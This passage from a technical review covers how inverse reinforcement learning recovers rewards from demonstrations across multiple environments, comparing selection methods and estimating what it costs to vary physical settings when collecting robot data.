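| No longer cares about B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | No preference |
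| Has not noticed the swap | 38% | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The "old buttons" are the ones that led to B, or kept the demonstrator there, before the swap. When the demonstrator pursues B less consistently than before, the learner attributes this to a liking for those buttons. Extra clumsiness does little harm here, but ignorance of the wiring does more because it leaves the agent with no reason to prefer B. The same behaviour could come from someone who no longer cares about B, perhaps because they went there for the heating and the weather has since warmed up, and in that case having no preference would be correct.

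In all five cases, the inferred reward fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly. The learner therefore needs information about how the demonstrator's skill, beliefs and tastes changed along with the dynamics.

### Beliefs and preferences

If the demonstrator's beliefs are known, the learner can correct for them by using the believed probabilities in its equations instead of the true ones. Suppose the demonstrator thinks each button is equally likely to lead to either place. The learner should then treat the second environment as one where the buttons make no difference. That environment and the original one together satisfy the rank condition, so the learner recovers the true reward from the same 50 per cent that misled it before.

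Usually the learner must also infer the demonstrator's beliefs, which leaves too many unknowns. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a new environment provides 400 independent facts about the demonstrator's policy. But the demonstrator's beliefs about where each action leads consist of 49,500 numbers, which may differ in every environment. More environments therefore do not help unless something limits the beliefs. It might be enough to assume that the demonstrator understands the grid and is wrong only about how often a move leads to an unintended square. Hong and colleagues cite work by Reddy and others in which inferring a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics led to more accurate rewards.

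In their survey, Rawat and Rust define both IRL and economists' dynamic discrete choice models as ways of inferring preferences from choices that people make based on their beliefs. In the survey's example of tennis serves, researchers could infer the players' beliefs because they already knew the reward. A learner can try to infer either the beliefs or the reward if it knows the other, but it cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

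The survey also describes a different explanation of why people's choices look random. Economists usually assume that people always choose the best action but know things the researcher cannot see. For example, a demonstrator who presses towards A may have a good reason to go there that day. With a suitable distribution for these hidden reasons, the economists' model gives the same choice probabilities as the entropy-regularised one.

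The two models therefore predict the same behaviour in every environment but support different conclusions about how to help. If 38 per cent of the presses are mistakes, an assistant should always take the demonstrator to B. If those presses reflect hidden reasons, always going to B would often go against what the demonstrator wanted. This is a more realistic case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because both planners are sensible descriptions of a person.

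### Using several environments to test the model

Defenders of IRL can reply that several environments make a wrong model easier to detect. An unrestricted reward can explain any policy in one environment, provided the policy gives every action some probability, but a single reward cannot explain every pair of such policies in two environments. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, only 199 of the 500 equations that link the two policies are independent if the pair satisfies the rank condition, so the policies must meet 301 further conditions for any reward to fit both. A demonstrator who reasons differently from the model will probably violate some of these conditions.

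The two-place example has only one such condition. The preference for button 2 over button 1, measured as a log ratio and summed over both places, must be the same before and after the swap. Every demonstrator in the table meets this condition because each treats A and B symmetrically. Larger and less symmetrical environments give stricter tests, but a learner with limited data must also decide whether a violation is due to chance.

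A violation shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The demonstrator may have had false beliefs, or their tastes may have changed. The researcher can try other planners and keep the one that fits best. This may correct a mistaken model of impatience, for example, but it cannot distinguish between planners that make the same predictions everywhere.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's biases from many similar tasks instead of specifying them in advance. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. One way to provide such knowledge is to include tasks where the reward is known. The learner can use these to find out how the demonstrator plans, then infer the rewards in other tasks, provided the demonstrator plans the same way in both. Another is to start with a model of a noisily rational planner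 and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this approach promising. Both methods add the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot come from behaviour alone.

An inaccurate model can also be useful. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips, fitting 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers surely do not choose routes exactly as the model assumes. But the learner can recommend better routes without separating drivers' tastes from their mistakes as cleanly as it would need to if roads or vehicles started to work differently.

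### Rewards that hold across demonstrators

Differences in demonstrators' habits or tastes can also be informative. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume demonstrators share a goal but pursue it in different ways. If most of them happen to take the same route, a learner that pools their demonstrations may reward the route itself. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the groups of demonstrators separate and look for one reward that explains every group's demonstrations.

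They do this by adding a penalty to the learner's objective. In the simplest version, the penalty is the squared difference between the average features of each group's trajectories and those that the learner's current reward predicts. A reward that fits the largest group well and the others badly therefore gets a high penalty, so the learner has to rely on features that matter to all the groups.

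Three groups of very unequal size took different routes across a grid, from one corner to the opposite one. Standard methods rewarded the squares on the observed paths. The penalised method produced a smoother reward that took all the routes into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged this by inspecting the rewards and did not test them on a grid with new obstacles.

They did test transfer on five simulated walking and running robots. They varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert's actions, learned a reward, and used it to train a new policy after changing the robot's body. When they changed the masses of the body parts, the new penalty gave a better average result than both no penalty and a standard smoothness penalty in 14 of 15 comparisons (three learning algorithms on each robot). For the two-legged walker with one of these algorithms, the average true reward was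 −3 without a penalty, 3,388 with the smoothness penalty and 4,163 with the new one.

Some of the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. On the four-legged robot, one comparison was 230 against 221, with standard deviations above 500. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set this strength.

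The method removes accidental correlations, such as the popularity of one route, but leaves the structural ambiguity between a reward for an action and the value of where the action leads. Suppose a hundred people with different habits use the two buttons before the swap. Adding the same shaping term to the reward leaves the predicted behaviour of each group unchanged, so the penalty does not change either. The method therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from the earlier rival that attached rewards to the buttons.

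Ovinnikov and colleagues note that the groups could instead come from environments with different dynamics. The penalty would then apply to a reward that fits only one of those environments, as the rival does. But in their experiments, the dynamics changed only after the learner had inferred the reward.

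## How many environments are needed and how to choose them

A learner can determine a reward up to a constant from two environments if it knows exactly how often an entropy-regularised demonstrator takes each action. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals much less, so the learner needs more environments. The number depends on whether the learner can build any environment or has to choose from a list.

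### Building any environment

Amin and Singh studied an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. The learner sets the dynamics freely and sees the demonstrator's complete policy in each environment. They proved that the learner can find each state's reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to within ε using a number of environments that grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

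The algorithm starts by finding the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and gives the demonstrator two actions in each, one to stay and one to move to the other state in the pair. The demonstrator therefore settles in the state with the higher reward. A single environment can include every pair, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state.

Suppose eight places, A to H, have rewards 3, 10, 0, 6, 1, 8, 4 and 2. The first environment pairs A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H, and the demonstrator settles in B, D, F and G. The second pairs B with D and F with G, and the demonstrator settles in B and F. The third pairs B with F, and the demonstrator settles in B. The second and third environments can also identify the worst place by pairing the places the demonstrator rejected in the first. The second also pairs A with C and E with H, where the demonstrator rejects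 C and E, and the third also pairs C with E, where it rejects C. After three environments, the learner knows that B is the best place and C the worst.

The algorithm then measures the other six places against B and C, which it makes impossible to leave. In each of the six, one button keeps the demonstrator there and the other is a gamble that leads to B with probability p and to C otherwise. For example, staying in A earns 3 per step and the gamble earns 10p on average, so the demonstrator gambles when p is above 0.3.

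The learner doesn't know this threshold and searches for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At p = 0.5 the demonstrator gambles, so A's rescaled reward is at most 0.5. At 0.25 they stay, and at 0.375 and 0.3125 they gamble. After four environments, the learner knows that the reward lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. The learner can use the same four environments to run a separate search in each of the other places. In D, for example, it tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and finds a reward between 0.5625 and 0.625.

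That makes seven environments for eight places. For 100 states and an error of at most 1 per cent of the range, 13 are enough, seven for the contests and six for the gambles. Doubling the number of states or halving the error adds one environment.

The number is this small because the learner sees what the demonstrator would choose in every state of each environment. A learner that only watches trajectories may need many demonstrations even when there are few environments. In the gambling environments, the demonstrator either stays where they started or ends up in the best or worst state permanently, so each trajectory reveals one choice. With 100 states, the learner would need a demonstration from each of the 98 states other than the best and worst, in each of the six environments, or 588 in all.

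The environments are also hard to build, because they may require exact transition probabilities, such as a door that leads to the kitchen 37.5 per cent of the time and to the cellar otherwise. Amin and Singh concede that such control is unrealistic, and they also consider a learner that must choose from a limited list of environments.

### Choosing from a limited list

Each demonstration by an optimal demonstrator rules out the rewards under which the observed policy would not be optimal. The remaining rewards form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and its volume measures how much the learner still doesn't know. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing the next environment. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy the demonstrator might show there that would remove the least volume, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

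Suppose the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a volume OPT using n environments. Amin and Singh proved that the greedy rule removes at least OPT − ε using n ln(OPT/ε) environments. If the best strategy needs 10 environments, about 46 are enough for the greedy rule to remove at least 99 per cent as much volume.

The proof relies on diminishing returns (submodularity). A demonstration never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier, because some of the rewards it rules out may already be gone. Therefore, at every step some environment closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT, so the gap shrinks geometrically.

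Volume can be a misleading measure when there are many states. A cube in 100 dimensions loses 99 per cent of its volume if each side shrinks by 4.5 per cent. A learner could therefore eliminate almost all the volume and still know little about the reward of any particular state.

Amin and Singh's experiment measured the error in the reward directly. It used the 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1, where even the best single maze had left an error above 5 on some square. This time, the learner saw the demonstrator's complete policy in a new maze every round. Two non-adaptive learners drew mazes at random. One placed each wall with probability 0.5, and the other varied the density of walls between rows and columns, producing a wider range of mazes. The greedy learner drew ten candidate mazes from this wider range each round and used 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate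 which maze would remove the most volume.

After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 for the greedy learner and 0.97 for the better of the two random ones. The greedy learner had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With an error that large, the random learner could still mistake a square with one of the smaller rewards, worth 1, for an empty one. Both random learners had almost stopped improving, perhaps because typical mazes gave them no new information.

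Most of the gain over a single maze came from variety alone, since random mazes reduced the error from more than 5 to about 1. Choosing the mazes carefully then removed almost three-quarters of the remaining error.

### Changing the task, or letting others choose it

A learner can also get new information without changing the environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known reward for a particular task to the demonstrator's own unknown reward, which depends only on the state. For example, a driver may have the task of parking and also care about not boxing in the neighbours.

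In the two-place example, where the demonstrator gets 1 per step in B and nothing in A, the learner could offer a payment for each step in A. If the demonstrator goes to B when the offer is 0.5 and stays in A when it is 1.5, being in B is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 more than being in A. The learner would then offer 1. With many states, the learner compares them all with one reference state at once. The number of tasks then grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states, as long as each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state. The method also requires the demonstrator to add the payment to their own reward at a known rate, which is a strong assumption about people.

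Amin and colleagues also studied an agent that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each new task, and the person gives a demonstration only if that policy would lose more than ε. The tasks can come in any order, even one designed to cause as many mistakes as possible.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward it still considers possible and acts on the reward at the centre. When it makes a mistake, the demonstration shows which half of the ellipsoid contains the true reward. The agent encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and continues. With d unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most

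2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Amin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

The bound depends heavily on d, the number of reward parameters. With rewards between −1 and 1, values on the same scale and a tolerance of 0.01, it allows about 164,000 mistakes when each of 100 states has a separate reward, but fewer than 200 when the reward is set by three weights on known features. Restricting the reward to fewer parameters therefore helps even a learner that sees many environments.

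If the same task keeps recurring, the agent may never identify the reward, because it copies the first demonstration and learns nothing more. This does no harm until the task changes. Amin and colleagues showed that the agent has identified the reward to within ε once no possible task could cause it to make another mistake.

They also adapted the method to demonstrations that are single trajectories. In this version, the person demonstrates from the state where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. A trajectory is a noisy sample of a policy, so the agent combines several before updating, and the bound grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε².

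Choosing the task reward can't make up for every limitation of a fixed environment. If no policy affects some part of the reward, such as a bonus for rain, no task reward will reveal it. Amin and colleagues therefore measure how widely the available policies differ in the states they visit, and their bound on the error in the reward grows as this spread shrinks. In the two-place example, task rewards also can't separate the true reward from the rival that attached rewards to the buttons. Adding the same task reward to both leaves them differing only by a shaping term, so they still produce the same behaviour. Amin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a reward that depends only on the state.

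### Looking for environments where the estimate may fail

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose the environment based on what the learner already believes about the reward. Villin and colleagues describe the method as targeting environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst.

The two-button example shows why this is sensible. Suppose the learner has seen demonstrations only before the electrician's visit and considers the true reward and its rival equally likely. In the original environment, going to B is optimal under both rewards, so the learner loses nothing by acting on either. After the swap, heading for A loses 1 under the true reward, and heading for B loses 7 under the rival. Even heading for A, the safer policy, has an expected regret of 0.5, so the learner should ask for a demonstration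 with the buttons swapped.

Buening and colleagues found that this approach produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did. They did not prove how many demonstrations it needs. It takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems the learner must solve for each choice grows with the round number and the number of available environments. With 100 environments, the twentieth choice would involve on the order of 2,000 such problems.

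### Comparisons, corrections and stops

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways, besides demonstrations, that a person can tell a robot what they want. In a comparison, the person says which of two trajectories they prefer. In a correction, they improve a trajectory that the robot has just carried out. They can also stop the robot, which the learner interprets to mean that they would rather it stand still from then on than do what it was about to do.

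If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the person's feedback is always right, every piece of feedback gives at least one linear inequality between the weights. For example, suppose someone takes ten steps to walk around a patch of lava when they could have crossed it in four, with one of those four on lava. Ignoring discounting, this shows that one step on lava is at least as bad as six extra steps.

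A single demonstration gives many inequalities because the demonstrator passes over several alternatives at every step. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback of a single kind in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the weights the most, and stops narrowed them down the least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. People can compare two bad routes, or two routes that start in different places, but demonstrations don't provide either kind of comparison.

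A single comparison between different starting places can even distinguish rewards that no number of demonstrations in the same environment could. In the original two-place environment, the learner could ask whether the person would rather start in A and stay there or start in B and stay there. Under the true reward, these options are worth 0 and 2, so the person would choose B. Under the rival, they are worth 0 and −2, so the person would choose A. Potential shaping changes a trajectory's total by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory starts, so the change cancels when trajectories share a start, as in demonstrations and corrections, but not when their starts differ.

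Larian and colleagues proved that a learner who can ask such questions sometimes still needs a second environment. An environment's feature-difference span consists of the differences in each feature between any two trajectories possible there, along with every combination of those differences. If another environment has a difference outside this span, even unlimited feedback of every kind in the first environment leaves some wrong weights that feedback in the second would rule out.

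The proof changes the true weights in a direction perpendicular to every difference in the first environment, which leaves all the comparisons there unchanged. A large enough change in that direction reverses one of the comparisons in the second environment.

Suppose that in one kitchen every fragile object is red and every red object is fragile. If a person always wants the robot to handle these objects slowly, no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop in that kitchen can show whether they care about fragility or colour. A second kitchen with a red plastic bowl would reveal which, because the bowl is red but not fragile. The dynamics could be identical in both kitchens, since the second only has to separate these two features.

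### Covering the useful feedback with few environments

Larian and colleagues also developed an algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), for a teacher who wants to use few environments and little feedback. It first lists every inequality that any candidate feedback in any training environment could supply. It then picks the environment that supplies the most inequalities and keeps adding the one that supplies the most new ones until the whole list is covered. It selects individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

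For example, suppose environment 1 can supply inequalities 1 to 4, environment 2 can supply 3 to 5, and environment 3 can supply 5 and 6. HSCOT picks environment 1 first. Environment 3 would then add two new inequalities and environment 2 only one, so HSCOT picks environment 3 next and never uses environment 2.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grids of 6 × 6 squares that shared a reward but had different layouts. They also tested it on 50 grids with lava, where the reward depended on the distance to the goal, the number of steps, and being on or next to lava. In each case they held out ten grids to test the learned reward. The baseline had the same budget but drew feedback at random from the training environments.

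In the plain grids, rewards learned with HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts for every kind of feedback, while random selection led to substantially higher regret. In the lava grids, regret with HSCOT was close to zero, and random selection again did worse.

| Feedback | Environments used by HSCOT | Environments used by random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, plain grids | 4.3 | 5.2 |
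| Demonstrations, lava grids | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons, lava grids | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops, lava grids | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT used fewer environments on average than random selection, but often only one or two fewer. Its lower regret therefore probably came mostly from using better environments and better feedback within them. HSCOT covered the complete list of inequalities, while random selection covered only a small fraction.

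The kind of feedback also mattered more when the selection was random. In the lava grids, the learner learned more from randomly chosen stops than from randomly chosen comparisons, because people stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

HSCOT's teacher has to know the true reward, because the algorithm uses the reward's numerical weights to work out the direction of each inequality. Anyone who had those weights could simply give them to the robot. The experiments are therefore most useful as an indication of how little feedback could be enough if someone chose it perfectly. A learner that doesn't yet know the reward has to choose feedback using its own estimate.

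### Choosing the environment with the most left to teach

In Villin and colleagues' method, the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments without knowing the reward. The demonstrator is entropy-regularised, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each demonstration has a fixed number of steps.

The learner measures information by curvature, which is how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour is to the weights. Each environment gives a different amount of information about each combination of weights, and these amounts add up over successive demonstrations. To calculate an environment's information gain, the learner divides the information another visit would add about each combination by the information it already has, then takes the largest ratio.

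Suppose the reward has two weights. A demonstration in one kitchen gives 4 units of information about the first weight and 0.1 about the second. A demonstration in another kitchen gives 0.5 and 2. After ten demonstrations in the first kitchen, the learner has 40 units about the first weight and 1 about the second. Another demonstration there would increase each total by a tenth, a gain of 0.1. A demonstration in the second kitchen would add 2 units to the 1 the learner has about the second weight, a gain of 2. The learner therefore chooses the second kitchen, and does so eleven times in a row before the first kitchen again has the larger gain.

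Villin and colleagues proved that the regret in each listed environment is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by a bound on the error of the estimate. A large gain means good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward the learner knows little about. The bound on regret is therefore weakest in the environment where the learner could learn the most.

The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so the learner needs a rough estimate of the reward before it can calculate the gains. It gets this estimate in a warm-up, visiting every environment in turn. After that, it always chooses the environment with the largest estimated gain.

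If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the n rounds, the worst regret across the list shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent weights the demonstrations can determine, not on the length of the list. The comparable bound for a learner that keeps visiting all the environments in turn does grow with the length of the list, because the learner keeps returning to environments where it can learn nothing more. But the guaranteed length of the warm-up also grows with the number of environments, so a longer list may need more rounds before the 1/n rate is guaranteed.

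For an environment outside the list, the bound has an additional term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term measures how much good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. If the list contained fifty climates, all with the original buttons, the term would remain for an environment with the buttons swapped, whichever climates the learner chose. Reducing it would require a list that includes environments that reveal those parts of the reward.

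### How much careful selection gained in tests

Villin and colleagues first tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner could choose from a list of ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations, one per round. In one set of lists, all ten environments differed from each other by similar amounts, and in another the differences were uneven. Villin and colleagues measured these differences by principal angles, which describe how differently two environments leave the reward undetermined. They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100.

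| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed evenly, variety accounted for nearly all of the reduction in regret. Rotating through the environments reduced regret from 18.18 to 3.15, and the best selection rule reduced it only slightly further. When the differences were uneven, rotation was hardly better than cloning the demonstrator's behaviour in one environment, while selection by information gain reduced regret by about a third. Environment design was a better choice than rotation only when the differences were uneven. In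 both cases, learning a reward in a single environment was worse than cloning the behaviour.

The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Villin and colleagues had set the warm-up to a third of the rounds, which they concluded was longer than necessary.

The largest reduction came from a second test, with 100 random mazes of 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that simple rotation reached with 100, which is the basis for the claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. Rotation used one demonstration on every maze, however uninformative, so the reduction depends on how many uninformative mazes the list contains. With the warm-up, the learner caught up with the version without it after about 60 demonstrations.

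The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked all three goals. When the rest of the maze was open, the simulated demonstrators, which were entropy-regularised, wandered at random, showing the learner that all the squares they could reach were equally good. A person in the same maze might search for a way out or give up, and the learner would mistake that for a preference between squares. The selection rule can therefore favour environments where the model of the demonstrator is least realistic.

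### When changing the environment is expensive

The methods make different demands, which makes it hard to compare the numbers of environments they need.

| Method | What it chooses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Dynamics, freely or from a list | An optimal demonstrator and their complete policy in each environment |
| Amin and colleagues | The task reward, or nothing | An optimal demonstrator, and a person who notices when the agent does badly |
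| Buening and colleagues | Environments where the estimate may fail | Many planning problems for each choice |
| Larian and colleagues | Environments and pieces of feedback | The true reward and feedback that is always right |
| Villin and colleagues | Environments from a list | Known features, known dynamics and a known level of randomness in the demonstrator |

Most of them also assume that changing the environment is easier than obtaining a demonstration. Villin and colleagues state this openly, arguing that a laboratory can easily vary the position, mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions, while every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Their rule may therefore require a different environment in every round.

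If rebuilding is expensive, changing the environment less often lowers the average cost per demonstration. Suppose a demonstration costs one unit and a change of environment costs ten. Changing the environment before every demonstration brings the average to 11 units, while collecting ten demonstrations in each environment brings it to two. None of these selection rules takes into account both the cost of a change and the information it would bring. HSCOT comes closest, because it minimises the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second, but it works only when the reward is already known.

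Villin and colleagues' guarantee allows the learner to collect a batch of demonstrations on each visit to an environment. Up to a certain batch size, the bound on regret depends on the total number of demonstrations. This limit is at least the number of weights the demonstrations can determine, multiplied by the square of the number of steps. With three weights and ten steps, the learner could collect 300 demonstrations per visit, although it would still need enough visits to complete the warm-up and the selection phase. A version of the method also chooses all the environments in advance, by calculating the gains as if the reward were zero everywhere, so a laboratory could plan its rebuilding before collecting any demonstrations.

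Where rebuilding a room is very expensive, it may be cheaper to ask a different question in the same room. Comparing starting in A with starting in B separated the two rewards without an electrician. No comparison would help in the kitchen where everything fragile is red, but buying a red plastic bowl would.

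## What it costs to vary environments for physical robots

Villin and colleagues treat a new environment as cheap because a laboratory can easily change an object's weight. A robot for people's homes also needs different rooms, which somebody has to find or build. Laboratories and robot makers have published enough about how they collect demonstrations to roughly estimate the cost. Most of these demonstrations train policies, not rewards, but anyone learning a reward would pay for the same rooms, robots and operators, and would also have to measure the dynamics.

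### Which physical changes count

Many physical changes alter the dynamics. A heavier pan gains less speed from the same push. A waxed floor lets wheels slip, damping slows a moving joint, and a weaker motor cannot produce as much force. A table that blocks the direct path to the sink also changes the dynamics.

Lighting, wallpaper and tablecloths change only what the camera records. If the state consists of the positions of the robot and the objects, a kitchen has the same transition tables by day and by night, so the night-time equations repeat the daytime ones and don't help to identify the reward. Varied lighting may still help with perception, such as recognising a pan in a dim room.

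Even a real change in dynamics can leave part of the reward undetermined. Suppose a demonstrator pushes a puck along a smooth table. The state is the puck's position x and speed v, and after one step

x′ = x + v and v′ = v + u/m,

where u is the force of the push and m the mass of the puck. A heavier puck gains less speed, but its next position depends only on its present position and speed. Any potential g that depends only on position therefore gives the shaping term g(x) − γg(x + v), whatever the mass. Demonstrations with a hundred different pucks couldn't reveal this term. Changing the friction, the damping or the motor wouldn't help either, because these also act on the speed.

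This ambiguity is mostly harmless because the term remains a shaping term with every weight, floor and motor, so it never affects which behaviour is best. It would matter for an agent with a different discount factor. In this model, if the rewards are bounded, two masses are enough to rule out every other non-constant shaping term, so a laboratory that swaps weights can learn nearly everything it needs for other weights.

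Moving furniture gives the learner limited information about the reward, because it changes the dynamics only where the furniture stands. Consider a robot on a 10-by-10 grid, where every move succeeds unless a barrier blocks it and leaves the robot in place. Suppose the learner adds the same potential v to the reward's value function in two layouts. If the crossing from square x to square y is open in both layouts, or blocked in both, the shaping term for that move is the same in each. If the crossing is open in one layout and blocked in the other, the terms match only if v(x) = v(y). The two layouts can therefore fail to rule out a non-constant potential unless the changed crossings link all the squares together. Linking them requires changing at least 99 of the grid's 180 crossings, and moving a sofa changes only a few.

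A slippery floor affects every square at once, which is why two noise levels were enough to learn the reward in the grid that Rolland and colleagues studied. Changes that affect only a few squares are more useful if the reward is a combination of a few known features, because the learner then doesn't need separate information about every square.

A different robot body changes the actions as well as the dynamics. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used data from several kinds of robot to train a model that controls household robots from camera images and instructions in everyday language. Their mobile robots have two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down, and each action consists of 18 or 19 numbers. Simpler robots need fewer numbers, so the team filled the unused places with zeros.

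This makes the lists equally long, but the same numbers can still represent different movements on different robots. The rank condition assumes that each state and action has the same reward in both environments. A learner with two kinds of robot would first have to restrict the reward, for example by making it depend only on what happens to the objects. It would then miss any preference about how the robot moves.

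### What one more environment costs

Construction can cost far more than the robots. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan with imitation kitchens and bedrooms. It covers up to 12,000 square metres and cost 200 million yuan ($29 million). The centre bought dozens of robots at 350,000 yuan each. If all 46 of its robots cost that much, the total was about 16 million yuan, or 8 per cent of the construction cost. The centre records about 100 usable hours a day. Assuming, for illustration, that it operates 250 days a year for five years, construction adds 1,600 yuan to the cost of each usable hour.

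China's largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, reproduces 16 scenarios at full size, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* puts investment in its first three phases at 200 million yuan, with 700 million planned for all five. The first sum works out to 12.5 million yuan per scenario, though it presumably also paid for equipment. These amounts are a poor guide to what a laboratory would pay for a second kitchen, because Chinese governments fund such centres partly to build up an industry, and the centres give robot makers customers while other demand is weak.

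Researchers who use real homes don't have to build environments, but they have to transport the robot to each home. Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of data with mobile robots in about 100 homes. They collected data in a wider range of homes with arms fixed to a surface or a stand, because these are much lighter and easier to transport than the mobile robots.

Collecting demonstrations in a new place requires more set-up than moving the robot. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of demonstrations from homes, offices and laboratories on three continents. The team mounted a robot arm on a wheeled desk and powered everything through a single cable. In each new place, the operator positioned the cameras, calibrated them with a chequerboard and listed the possible tasks, then typically recorded up to 100 trajectories, or about 20 minutes of data.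 The team also cites safety and logistics as obstacles to working outside a controlled laboratory.

Someone also has to put the objects back between demonstrations. In Shijingshan, a robot records one sample every two minutes and produces about four hours of data a day, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents a dataset recorded with 100 robots in a 4,000-square-metre facility. When its operators drop an object, they can often pick it up and carry on without a reset. About 1 per cent of the recordings contain such a recovery. These should be useful for learning a reward, because they show what the demonstrator does in states that a demonstration without mistakes never reaches.

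Every repetition also wears the robot down. If a robot costs 350,000 yuan and lasts 5,000 hours (an illustrative figure), an hour of use costs 70 yuan, whether the operator is practising or recording.

Measuring the dynamics can take longer than recording the demonstrations. At one move per second, sampling a grid of 100 squares and four actions as often as Rolland and colleagues' bound requires would take 5,000 hours, more than the 2,976 hours in the whole AgiBot World dataset. But if only a pan's weight changes, a kitchen scale can measure it. The robot maker AGIBOT says its newer dataset records force and contact as well as movement, which could help a learner estimate friction from the demonstrations themselves.

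Finally, the operator must adapt to each change in dynamics. Otherwise the learner will treat clumsiness with a heavier pan, for example, as a preference. AgiBot World's collection process includes operator training and a trial of each task before formal recording. A laboratory that varies the dynamics would have to repeat some of that training after every change and discard the practice runs. It could time each attempt and start recording when the times stop falling, but they can also level off because the operator has settled into a bad habit.

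Collecting data takes a lot of staff time even when the robot stays in one place. The Wuhan centre employs 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts. If all of them work every day, one usable hour takes 5.6 hours of trainers' time, not counting the time to label the recordings. Methods have improved or the count has changed since then. In November 2026, a centre in the city had 40 trainers and produced more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about one per trainer per minute over an eight-hour shift, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026).

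### How widely robot datasets vary their surroundings

The large collections differ greatly in how they balance the number of places against the number of repetitions in each. The table also includes a Beijing facility with more than 150 robots in 40 configurations, described in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The last column shows the average recorded time per place.

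| Collection | Places | Recorded hours | Hours per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 564 scenes | 350 | 0.6 |
| π0.5, mobile robots | About 100 homes | About 400 | 4 |
| AgiBot World | 106 scenes | 2,976 | 28 |
| Beijing facility | Over 30 scenarios | Nearly 30,000 | Up to 1,000 |

DROID's robots moved often and recorded little in each place. Fifty people used 18 robots to collect data in 52 buildings over 12 months. They recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations and marked roughly another 16,000 attempts as failures. Each person recorded only seven hours on average, but many were probably researchers with other work, so the figure doesn't measure how long the moves took.

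Pooling existing recordings avoids the work of setting up new environments. Khazatsky and colleagues count 1.4 million trajectories from 311 scenes in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of earlier datasets. But the collection includes 22 kinds of robot, so a method that learns rewards from it would have to handle actions that don't match from one robot to another.

The easiest way to vary environments is to record demonstrations without the robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used demonstrations that people recorded with a camera-equipped, hand-held gripper, which they carried from place to place. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough demonstrations to train policies for two tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. For each task they visited 32 places and aimed for 50 demonstrations in each. The policies succeeded in about 90 per cent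 of trials in eight new places.

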